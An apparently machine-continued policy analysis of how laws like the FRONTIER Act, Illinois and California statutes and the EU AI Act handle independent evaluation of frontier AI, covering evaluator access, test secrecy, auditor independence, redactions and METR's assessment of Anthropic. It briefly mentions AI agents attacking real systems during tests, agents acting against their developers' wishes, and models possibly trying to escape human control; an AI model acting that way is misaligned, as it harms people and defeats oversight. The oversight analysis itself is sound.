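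Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could undermine other disclosure laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, supports greater transparency. Its brief, described in the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems. A duty to show records confidentially to an evaluator would probably be easier to defend against the trade secret argument, because competitors wouldn't see the records.

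### Keeping test questions from developers

Evaluators also need some test questions that no developer has seen. If a developer has the questions, it can train on them, and the test will then measure memory or rehearsed refusals. This can happen without dishonesty, for example if an engineer adds a folder of old tests to the training data.

Running a test exposes its questions to the developer, because they pass through the developer's computers. The European Commission can require a developer to turn off logging for this reason, but the FRONTIER Act has no similar provision for its verifiers. Without that protection, a careful evaluator would use each question in only one test. With 1,000 questions and 200 per evaluation, the questions would run out after five evaluations.

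Checking for overlap is also difficult because the evaluator has to compare secret questions with secret training data. If the evaluator sends the questions to the developer to search for, they are no longer secret. The evaluator could instead run the search on an isolated computer at the developer's offices and erase the questions afterwards. Cryptographic matching might eventually let each side keep its data private, but Shen and colleagues warn that these methods depend on exact matches, so a small change of wording can defeat them.

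An easier precaution is to put a unique, meaningless string of characters in the test file. If the model can later complete that string, its developer almost certainly trained it on the file. But a developer can delete the string and still train on the questions, so a model's failure to complete the string is only weak evidence that it wasn't trained on them.

The developer should not hold the test questions. A private verifier is a better choice, but it depends on developers for income and might be tempted to give a client hints. Paying for a test can also give a developer influence over it, and Shen and colleagues note that exclusive deals for data, including test sets, are beginning to appear. A public testing institute has no clients and can protect questions about weapons, which may themselves be dangerous. But if one institute held every question, a single leak could compromise all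 the tests.

A public institute could sensibly hold a core set of test questions and lend it to verifiers, who would add their own. The rules should require verifiers to disclose who paid for each test and who had seen it. Developers also need a way to challenge bad questions, since a test with errors in its answer key would be unfair to them. The institute could show developers the retired questions, except any that would help someone build a weapon.

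### Personal data in bias tests

Some evaluations require information about real people. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) gives the example of a system that recommends whether to approve loans. To find out whether it discriminates, an evaluator may need personal data about the applicants. The evaluator couldn't tell from an overall approval rate of 60% whether the system approves white applicants more often than equally creditworthy Black applicants. They would need each applicant's ethnicity, finances and result, and many applicants would not want a stranger to have that information.

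European law gives special protection to data on such matters as ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use these data exceptionally, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough.
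- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
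- The provider records why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

The ban on access by other parties protects applicants, but read literally, it would also keep the data from an independent evaluator. Only the provider could then test its system for bias with the most informative data. To work around this, the evaluator could write the test and the provider could run it, returning only totals for each group. But the evaluator would have to trust that the provider ran the test properly, and totals for very small groups could still identify people. A legislature could instead allow a vetted evaluator to examine the data on the provider's premises under the same conditions.

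These rules matter less for tests of catastrophic risk, which rarely need personal data. The rules are part of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to 2027 and 2028, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions*.

### How long to keep records

A right to see records is useful only if the records still exist. The text of the FRONTIER Act sets different periods for different documents:

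| Document | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Annual compliance audit report | As long as the developer has a frontier model deployed, plus five years |
| Licensed verifier's assessment report and supporting materials | Five years after the assessment |
| Information removed from a developer's public reports | Five years after publication |

Under the rule for assessments, if a verifier finished an assessment in March 2029, both the verifier and the developer could destroy the supporting test records in March 2034, even if the developer was still selling the model. If the model then contributed to a disaster in 2035, investigators might be unable to find out what the tests had shown. Congress could fix this by requiring test records to be kept for as long as the audit report. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for 10 years after the system goes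 on the market.

The bill's retention rules also don't expressly require a developer to log every run of its own tests. An abandoned run that no assessment relied on might not count as supporting material, so a developer could delete it. The under secretary of commerce could require such a log in the minimum standards for safety frameworks.

Developers could also alter records before an evaluator sees them. A law could make such changes detectable by requiring developers to send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each file when they create it. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The regulator wouldn't need to hold the file itself. A fingerprint can't show that the file was complete or accurate to begin with, but an evaluator could tell if a developer rewrote a bad result after an accident.

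Keeping records for years conflicts with the duty to delete sensitive personal data. For a bias test, the provider could delete the data about individuals and keep the test code, the settings and the totals for each group. Later evaluators could then check the method and the arithmetic, but they would need new data to repeat the test.

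## Choosing evaluators and keeping them independent

An evaluator with full access and complete records still has to be willing to report what it finds. Suppose the evaluator of the virology model finds that the model refuses 80% of new dangerous requests, but the developer wants to publish 92%. If the developer chose the evaluator, pays its fee and will decide next year whether to hire it again, the evaluator has an incentive to persuade itself that the leaked questions didn't matter much.

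### Who could do the work

A legislature has five main kinds of evaluator to choose from, and it can use more than one.

| Evaluator | What it knows best | Who pays | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The model's history, including the tests that went wrong | The developer | Their managers want to release the model |
| An auditor the developer hires | Records, procedures and how other companies work | The developer | It goes easy on the client to keep the contract |
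| A licensed private verifier | The same, plus testing methods that officials have approved | The developer | Too few firms qualify, or officials license weak ones |
| A government body | Secret intelligence about weapons and attacks | Taxpayers | It can't hire enough experts, or politicians lean on it |
| Outside researchers acting on their own | Strange uses and failures that nobody asked about | Grants, universities or nobody | They have little access, and the developer can ban them |

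The developer's staff will do most of the testing under any law, because they can start while the model is still training and repeat a test every night. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. This claim is slightly overstated because government institutes also test some models, though they have mostly done so by agreement with the developers.

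A government institute doesn't risk losing a client when it reports unfavorable results. But it has to compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and a government that wants to use the same models in its own agencies may be reluctant to find problems with them.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) compares these embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has started work under these terms. The company is also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and shouldn't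 own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

The comparison with banks is weak in one respect, because bank supervisors are there by law and the bank can't dismiss them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works out of a shared research center that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

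Social ties are hard to avoid in such a small field, and METR at least discloses them. It has also been willing to embarrass its host. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Revocable access is a more serious problem, but a law could solve it by giving the evaluator a right to stay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for federal legislation.

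### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Gujarat required its more polluting plants to choose and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

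The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund, instead of the plant, paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians went back and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
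- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit.

Auditors working under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

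### How much of this carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest change to copy. Developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could pay evaluators from it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would already charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of their registration, so Congress could collect money for evaluations the same way.

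Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluations. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors, but there might be only two evaluators who can test a frontier model's knowledge of viruses. An evaluator also needs weeks to learn how a developer's systems work, so drawing a new one every year would waste what the last one learned. A public body could instead assign an evaluator for, say, three years, and not let the developer end the appointment early. The evaluator then wouldn't need to please the developer to keep the job, even if it wasn't chosen at random.

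Repeat measurements worked because the smoke had a true particle count that a second technician could find. Much of what people want to know about AI cannot be checked this way. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Two honest evaluators could disagree about that, and nobody could pay them for accuracy until somebody knew the right answer. A second evaluator could still check whether a model's refusal rate is 80% or 92%, or whether the developer ran a test it had promised in its safety framework. Repeat checks would therefore work best for compliance audits and simple measurements.

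A Gujarati factory could drop an awkward auditor, but a leading AI developer is also big enough to hire the profession's best people. An evaluator who hopes to work there next year may go easy on the developer, even if nobody offers a bribe. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. These would keep some qualified people out of auditing for a time, since the field is small and many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them by building them.

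Drafters should be careful about relying on this experiment. The researchers introduced their changes as a package, so central payment alone might not have made much difference. The plants also had a regulator with the power to punish them, and probably cleaned up because accurate reports made punishment more likely. An honest AI evaluator whose reports went to an agency without any powers might not change a developer's behavior at all.

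### What the independence rules require

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Official approval | Ties the rules address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor | The developer | No license | Financial interests; pay that depends on the results |
| FRONTIER Act compliance auditor | The developer | No license | The same |
| FRONTIER Act licensed verifier | The developer | License | Ties to the AI industry, with details left to regulation |
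| EU independent expert | The European Commission | Appointment | Shared owners, managers, staff or resources; recent contracts with any developer |
| Evaluator under Anthropic's leaked draft bill | The developer | Registration | Pay that depends on the results |

When Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on what it finds. These bans are sensible, but they would have changed little in the old Gujarat system, where a factory that disliked its auditor's findings could hire a different auditor next time.

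Illinois may also struggle to find auditors. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the statute requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist yet. Large accounting and consulting firms could fill part of the gap, because they know how to examine a company's internal controls and are big enough to survive losing one client. But they may sell the same client other services. Accenture, for instance, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt its Claude models. Congress barred financial auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but neither of the Illinois bans clearly covers selling other services to an audited developer.

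Under that reform, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers define a company's controls and an auditor attests to them. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares the audits in the draft that became the FRONTIER Act to these. Such assessments drift toward box-ticking unless the standard behind them sets minimum requirements. An auditor who doesn't understand the virology test is particularly likely to check only that the developer ran one.

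**The FRONTIER Act.** The bill has the same two bans for compliance auditors and extends the first, so the developer can't have a financial interest in the auditor either. It also requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

The licensed verifiers, who would judge the very large developers, would follow different rules. To get a license, an applicant would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, name its subcontractors and describe its staff's qualifications. The under secretary of commerce would have to find every element of its plan adequate. Verifiers would also report where their money comes from and audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The two explicit bans wouldn't apply to verifiers unless the under secretary added them by regulation, which would be wise.

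The under secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards. The verifier can keep its license only by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer was to blame for not making them. A verifier that accepted the 92% refusal rate would therefore risk losing its license. It could protect itself by reporting 80% and recommending more training.

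This counters the verifier's wish to please a client, but only if somebody discovers the failure. A model can have poor safeguards for years before anything goes wrong. The rule may also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by recommending every fix they can think of, which would make it hard for officials to tell which ones matter.

A developer could still switch verifiers after a harsh report, since the bill sets no minimum term. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. Congress could also require developers to disclose when they change verifiers and whether they had disagreed with the previous one, as American public companies must do when they change auditors.

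The bill would largely shield verifiers from lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury resulting from willful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that was merely careless would be immune. Liability for a single catastrophe could bankrupt any evaluator, so few firms would take the job without some protection. But the bill's fines also apply only to developers, so a bad verifier would mainly risk losing its license. Congress could keep the liability protection and still allow modest fines for careless work.

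The shortage of evaluators also affects the timetable. The very large developers wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the under secretary licensed one with the capacity to take them on. If no applicant was good enough, the duty would never begin, and the under secretary might license a weak applicant to avoid that. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report each year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

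**The European Union.** When the European Commission evaluates a model itself, it can appoint independent experts, so the developer neither chooses nor employs them. Under its July 2026 regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, what contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission. Each expert must declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment.

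The Commission weighs these factors, and none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban might leave almost nobody to choose from, because the best evaluators have usually worked for at least one developer. But 12 months is a short look-back period, since an expert whose large contract ended 13 months ago might hope for another. The words "at least" let the Commission look further back.

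The regulation also lets the developer object to an expert. The Commission can end the appointment if the developer's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert isn't suitable. Nobody else has the same formal right. The developer will use it against experts who are too close to a competitor, but has no reason to report that an expert is too close to the developer itself. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing the declarations of interest, so that journalists and researchers could spot conflicts the developer chose not to mention.

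### Competing to be lenient

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, has much looser rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and they would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them.

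Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Suppose two registered evaluators bid for the virology work. One asks for $2 million, 20 days and permission to fine-tune the model. The other would spend four days asking the model ordinary questions and charge $200,000. Both bids satisfy the payment rule because neither fee depends on the result, but the cheaper evaluator is much less likely to discover the 80%.

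A working auditor raises the same worry in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible audit market also protects auditors who do the job properly from being undercut by those who don't. The article is about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Competition doesn't always reward leniency, because a developer that wants to reassure large customers may choose a strict evaluator. But those developers would do so without a law, and a mandate is supposed to reach the others. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that mistakes would have serious consequences under the leaked draft, because the evaluator would probably be the government's only way to see inside the developer.

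Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino said the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law. He said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws to make clearer that states keep an important role in areas such as "standards for independent evaluators". According to Hashim, Cimino also suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other criticisms.

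Letting states set the standards would help, because one large state with a strict licensing rule could raise quality across the country. But it would take time, since even Illinois doesn't license its auditors. Until a state licensed auditors, developers would still choose their own, so Bullock's prediction and the Gujarat problem would still apply.

Licensing has its own dangers, because an official can refuse a license to a critic or give one to a friend, and existing license holders have an interest in keeping entry requirements high. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licenses, which would make abuse more visible, but one political appointee would still make the decision.

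### Assurance levels

A shallow evaluation is easier to sell if readers can't tell it from a deep one. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

At AAL-1, the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. This matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust, and look at risks across the whole company. The proposal sets this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

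In the virology case, an evaluator working at a low level might accept the developer's word that the model it tested is the one on sale, while one working at a higher level would check. Both might report a refusal rate of 80%, but a regulator could trust the second report more. The $2 million evaluator could also advertise its higher level, which the $200,000 one couldn't honestly claim.

Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act uses such levels. A legislature could require every audit report to state its level, and could ask the largest developers for AAL-2. Requiring AAL-3 before anyone knows how to do it would be a mistake, because auditors would either refuse the work or claim a level they hadn't reached.

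Somebody also has to check that evaluators label their work honestly. The proposal recommends an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American financial auditors. This would be the closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a finding, but the bill doesn't require a different verifier to do it. If a different team rechecked a few randomly chosen reports each year, every verifier would know that its own report might be checked.

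Several of the proposal's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in governments requiring more evaluations. They also know better than most people what an evaluator can find out at each level.

### Protecting outside testers

Researchers acting on their own need no contract with the developer, so they are not under pressure to please a client, but they also have no right to use its system. The developer's terms of use may forbid the requests a safety test requires, and a researcher who sends 200 questions about dangerous viruses looks the same as someone trying to make one. The developer can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

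A safe harbor is a promise, in law or in a company's policy, that people who test in good faith won't be penalized for it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes two kinds. A legal safe harbor protects researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one protects their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a company can stop a legal test by suspending the researcher's account.

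Computer security has a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it covers only research into security flaws, which may not include serious problems such as a chatbot giving worse medical advice to women.

It is hard to write a law that protects researchers without also protecting attackers. Criminals would claim to be researchers if a claim were enough for protection, and developers could exclude their critics if they decided who qualified. An independent body could register researchers and their test plans in advance, and hear appeals when a developer closed an account. Researchers would have to report dangerous findings privately first, avoid other people's data and stop once they had shown the problem. Registration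 would still burden people who find a flaw by accident, so the law should also protect unregistered people who report promptly.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends targeted safe harbors that are conditional on following established good practice and don't leave a gap in liability. Avoiding that gap matters more now that AI agents have attacked real systems during tests. A safe harbor should stop a developer from suing a researcher for breaking its terms of use, but a hospital whose computers went down because of the test should still be able to claim damages.

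The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the under secretary. The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer, but could choose whether to review one from the public. A university researcher might therefore find the same flaw as the developer, report it on the same day and never get an answer. Congress could at least require a reply within a fixed time to any report with evidence that others can reproduce.

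## Reporting results, redactions and false statements

A regulator, a hospital that wants to buy the virology model and a newspaper reader would all want the evaluator to report the model's true refusal rate of 80%, but they would use it differently.

To judge whether releasing the model was reasonable, the regulator needs the full report, including the requests the model answered, its answers, and what the developer refused to show the evaluator. The hospital needs to know how the version on sale behaves in the languages its staff use, and what precautions to take. The public needs the refusal rate, the method, and enough detail for outside experts to challenge both. It doesn't need the model's answers, which might help someone make a virus.

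A law could serve all three audiences by requiring one full report and a public copy that leaves out the dangerous parts. This is safer than letting the developer write a separate report for each audience, because the developer could then report the same result as 80% to the regulator and 92% to its customers.

### What a report must contain

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on how developers and researchers report evaluations. It sorts the problems into three groups: readers can't repeat the test, can't find or understand the results, or can't use them to assess risks and question the developer.

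They propose a short standard summary, or card. It lists the languages and the types of input and output that the developer tested. For each test, it gives the benchmark, the score, how the testers calculated it, and how they prompted the model. It also names any outside evaluator and links to that evaluator's findings on the same version of the model. The developer should publish a way to challenge its claims, with a named team and a timetable for answering.

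Dhar and colleagues tried out the format by filling in cards for three models. The card for a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba lists 63 languages and 11 capability benchmarks, but its rows for safety tests and outside assessments are empty. The card for the open model OLMo 2 gives a safety score of 80.6 without naming the metric. Empty rows are useful because readers can see at once what is missing, which can be hard to notice in a long report.

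A card like this leaves out some of what matters in a test for dangerous abilities. STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, also covers how the test relates to a real threat, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how well people do on the same tasks.

Here is a short invented report on the virology model: "Our staff and outside specialists tested the new model for biological risk. It refused 92% of 200 dangerous requests, and we consider it safe to release."

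| What a reader needs | What the report gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | "The new model" | Whether customers get the same version, with the same filters |
| Languages | Nothing | Whether the model also refuses in, say, Russian |
| Test questions | 200 dangerous requests | Who wrote them, and whether the model trained on them |
| Scoring | "Refused" | Who judged the answers, and how they counted partial refusals |
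| Effort | Nothing | How many times testers tried each request, and whether they rephrased it |
| Other runs | Nothing | Whether 92% was the only result or the best of five |
| Outside evaluators | "Outside specialists" | Their names, their access and their own conclusions |
| Standard | "Safe to release" | What refusal rate would have stopped the release |
| Challenges | Nothing | Whom to contact about a mistake |

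Every sentence in the invented report could be true, and a reader would still learn very little from it. The developer already has almost all of the missing information and could add it in a page. The exception is the refusal rate that would have stopped the release, which the developer may never have set.

Disclosure varies widely in practice. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about their data, computing power, models and effects. In the December 2025 edition, the average was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall may come from changes in the questions and the companies covered. The scores predate California's law, and they measure how much a company discloses, not whether those disclosures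 are true.

### What developers must publish and what they can remove

California requires a frontier developer to publish a release report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must generally describe and justify what they removed, and keep it for five years.

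The table compares this with the audit reports in Illinois and the audit and verifier's reports in the FRONTIER Act's text.

| | California release report | Illinois audit report | FRONTIER Act audit report | FRONTIER Act verifier's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | By deployment | Every year from 2028 | Every year, public within 30 days of receipt | At least every six months, public within 30 days of receipt |
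| Who has an explicit right to the full text | No state body | No state body | Under secretary | Under secretary and attorney general |

The state agency and the attorney general that receive the Illinois audit report have no explicit right to the unredacted version. The auditor, a private firm that the developer hired, could therefore know more than the state that relies on its work. The attorney general might obtain the full report through an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one, which the redactions might hide.

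The FRONTIER Act is better on this point, though untidily drafted. One clause gives the under secretary and the attorney general access to the compliance audit only in redacted form. Another requires the developer to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publishing. Together, they probably give the under secretary the full audit but not the attorney general, who would have to take the developer to court to get it.

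The bill treats the verifier's report more strictly. The verifier must send it to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first. The attorney general can request the full report and its supporting materials. The bill allows redactions "only to the extent reasonably necessary", a limit missing from the rule for audits and release reports. If a federal official or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction removes too much, the under secretary must review it within 30 days. Journalists and researchers can't ask for a review. The bill has no such procedure for audits or release reports, although the under secretary could create one.

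Both redaction rules let a developer protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms". Hiding how a filter detects requests about viruses is sensible, since attackers could use the details to get past it. But a developer might use the same phrase to justify hiding that the filter fails one time in five. Congress could let developers redact explanations of how a safeguard works while requiring them to publish how well it works.

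The duty to publish also doesn't cover withdrawn findings. If a verifier learns that an earlier favorable finding is no longer valid, it must tell the under secretary and the developer within seven days, but only regular assessment reports have to be published, not these supplemental ones. If a favorable report appeared in March and the verifier withdrew its conclusion in April, the developer could leave the March report on its website, and the public might not learn of the change until the next regular report, about six months later. A short public notice of the withdrawal would fix this without revealing any secrets.

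### False statements and honest mistakes

Publication rules are of little use if developers can lie in what they publish. California bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their safety frameworks. These bans can cover statements in blog posts and interviews as well as official reports.

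The law exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Without this exception, a developer that honestly predicted low risk could break the law whenever a prediction turned out wrong, and its lawyers would advise it to make no predictions. If a manager believes the 92% figure because nobody looked at the other four runs, the statement may be honest but unreasonable, and so not exempt.

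The FRONTIER Act's main ban is much narrower. It applies only to the release report, and only if the developer "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression. It would not cover the careless manager, or a chief executive who exaggerated the model's safety on television. The bill has the same good-faith exception, but it matters less here, because a developer that knows its statement is inaccurate can rarely claim to have made it in good faith.

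The words "false impression" cover some literally true reports. A developer that deliberately published only the best result from its five refusal tests could break the rule. The bill is stricter about what very large developers tell the under secretary after an assessment, since it penalizes material misstatements and omissions there without requiring proof that the developer knew about them.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, publicly accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's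 wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

The dispute is about the meaning of a promise that OpenAI wrote itself. If a company can reasonably read its framework in two ways, it can probably claim that its statement about following the framework was reasonable. A state could reduce this problem by requiring developers to publish their interpretation of an unclear commitment before they rely on that interpretation to release a model.

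### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, METR saw a great deal of information but could publish only some of it. This speedup matters because a company whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards or regulators are ready.

METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access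 to try the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence METR could publish came mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
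|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their work by a factor of about 12. METR gave this estimate little weight. Brinsa points out that an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

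The published numbers alone are consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly three times the old speed. METR's judgment also depended heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted. According to Bot Mutiny, this included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can't check, for example, whether METR was right that AI caused most of the speed-up.

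METR had some protection because its terms let it disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether its findings depended on that information. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. But before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

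Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The report was about AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside the companies, a topic that probably reveals less about how to build a better model.

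Anthropic said it made the November redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. This is a serious argument, since a report meant to warn people about fast progress shouldn't help competitors go faster. But the redactions also suit Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell how much of the removed text would help other developers. Most importantly, the argument is much weaker against showing the evidence to a regulator in confidence than against publishing it.

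A committee of the British House of Commons tested that distinction in November, when it asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on December 4. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that a case against publication "does not preclude" showing the report to a parliamentary committee.

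### What Anthropic's own risk reports left out

METR also compared what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said that estimate was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

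METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed that threshold.

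The public sentence would be hard to call a false statement, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two. But the sentence sounded more certain than the company was. Under the FRONTIER Act, whether it was false would matter only if it also appeared in a release report. A better rule would require developers to include the range they consider plausible with any estimate they publish.

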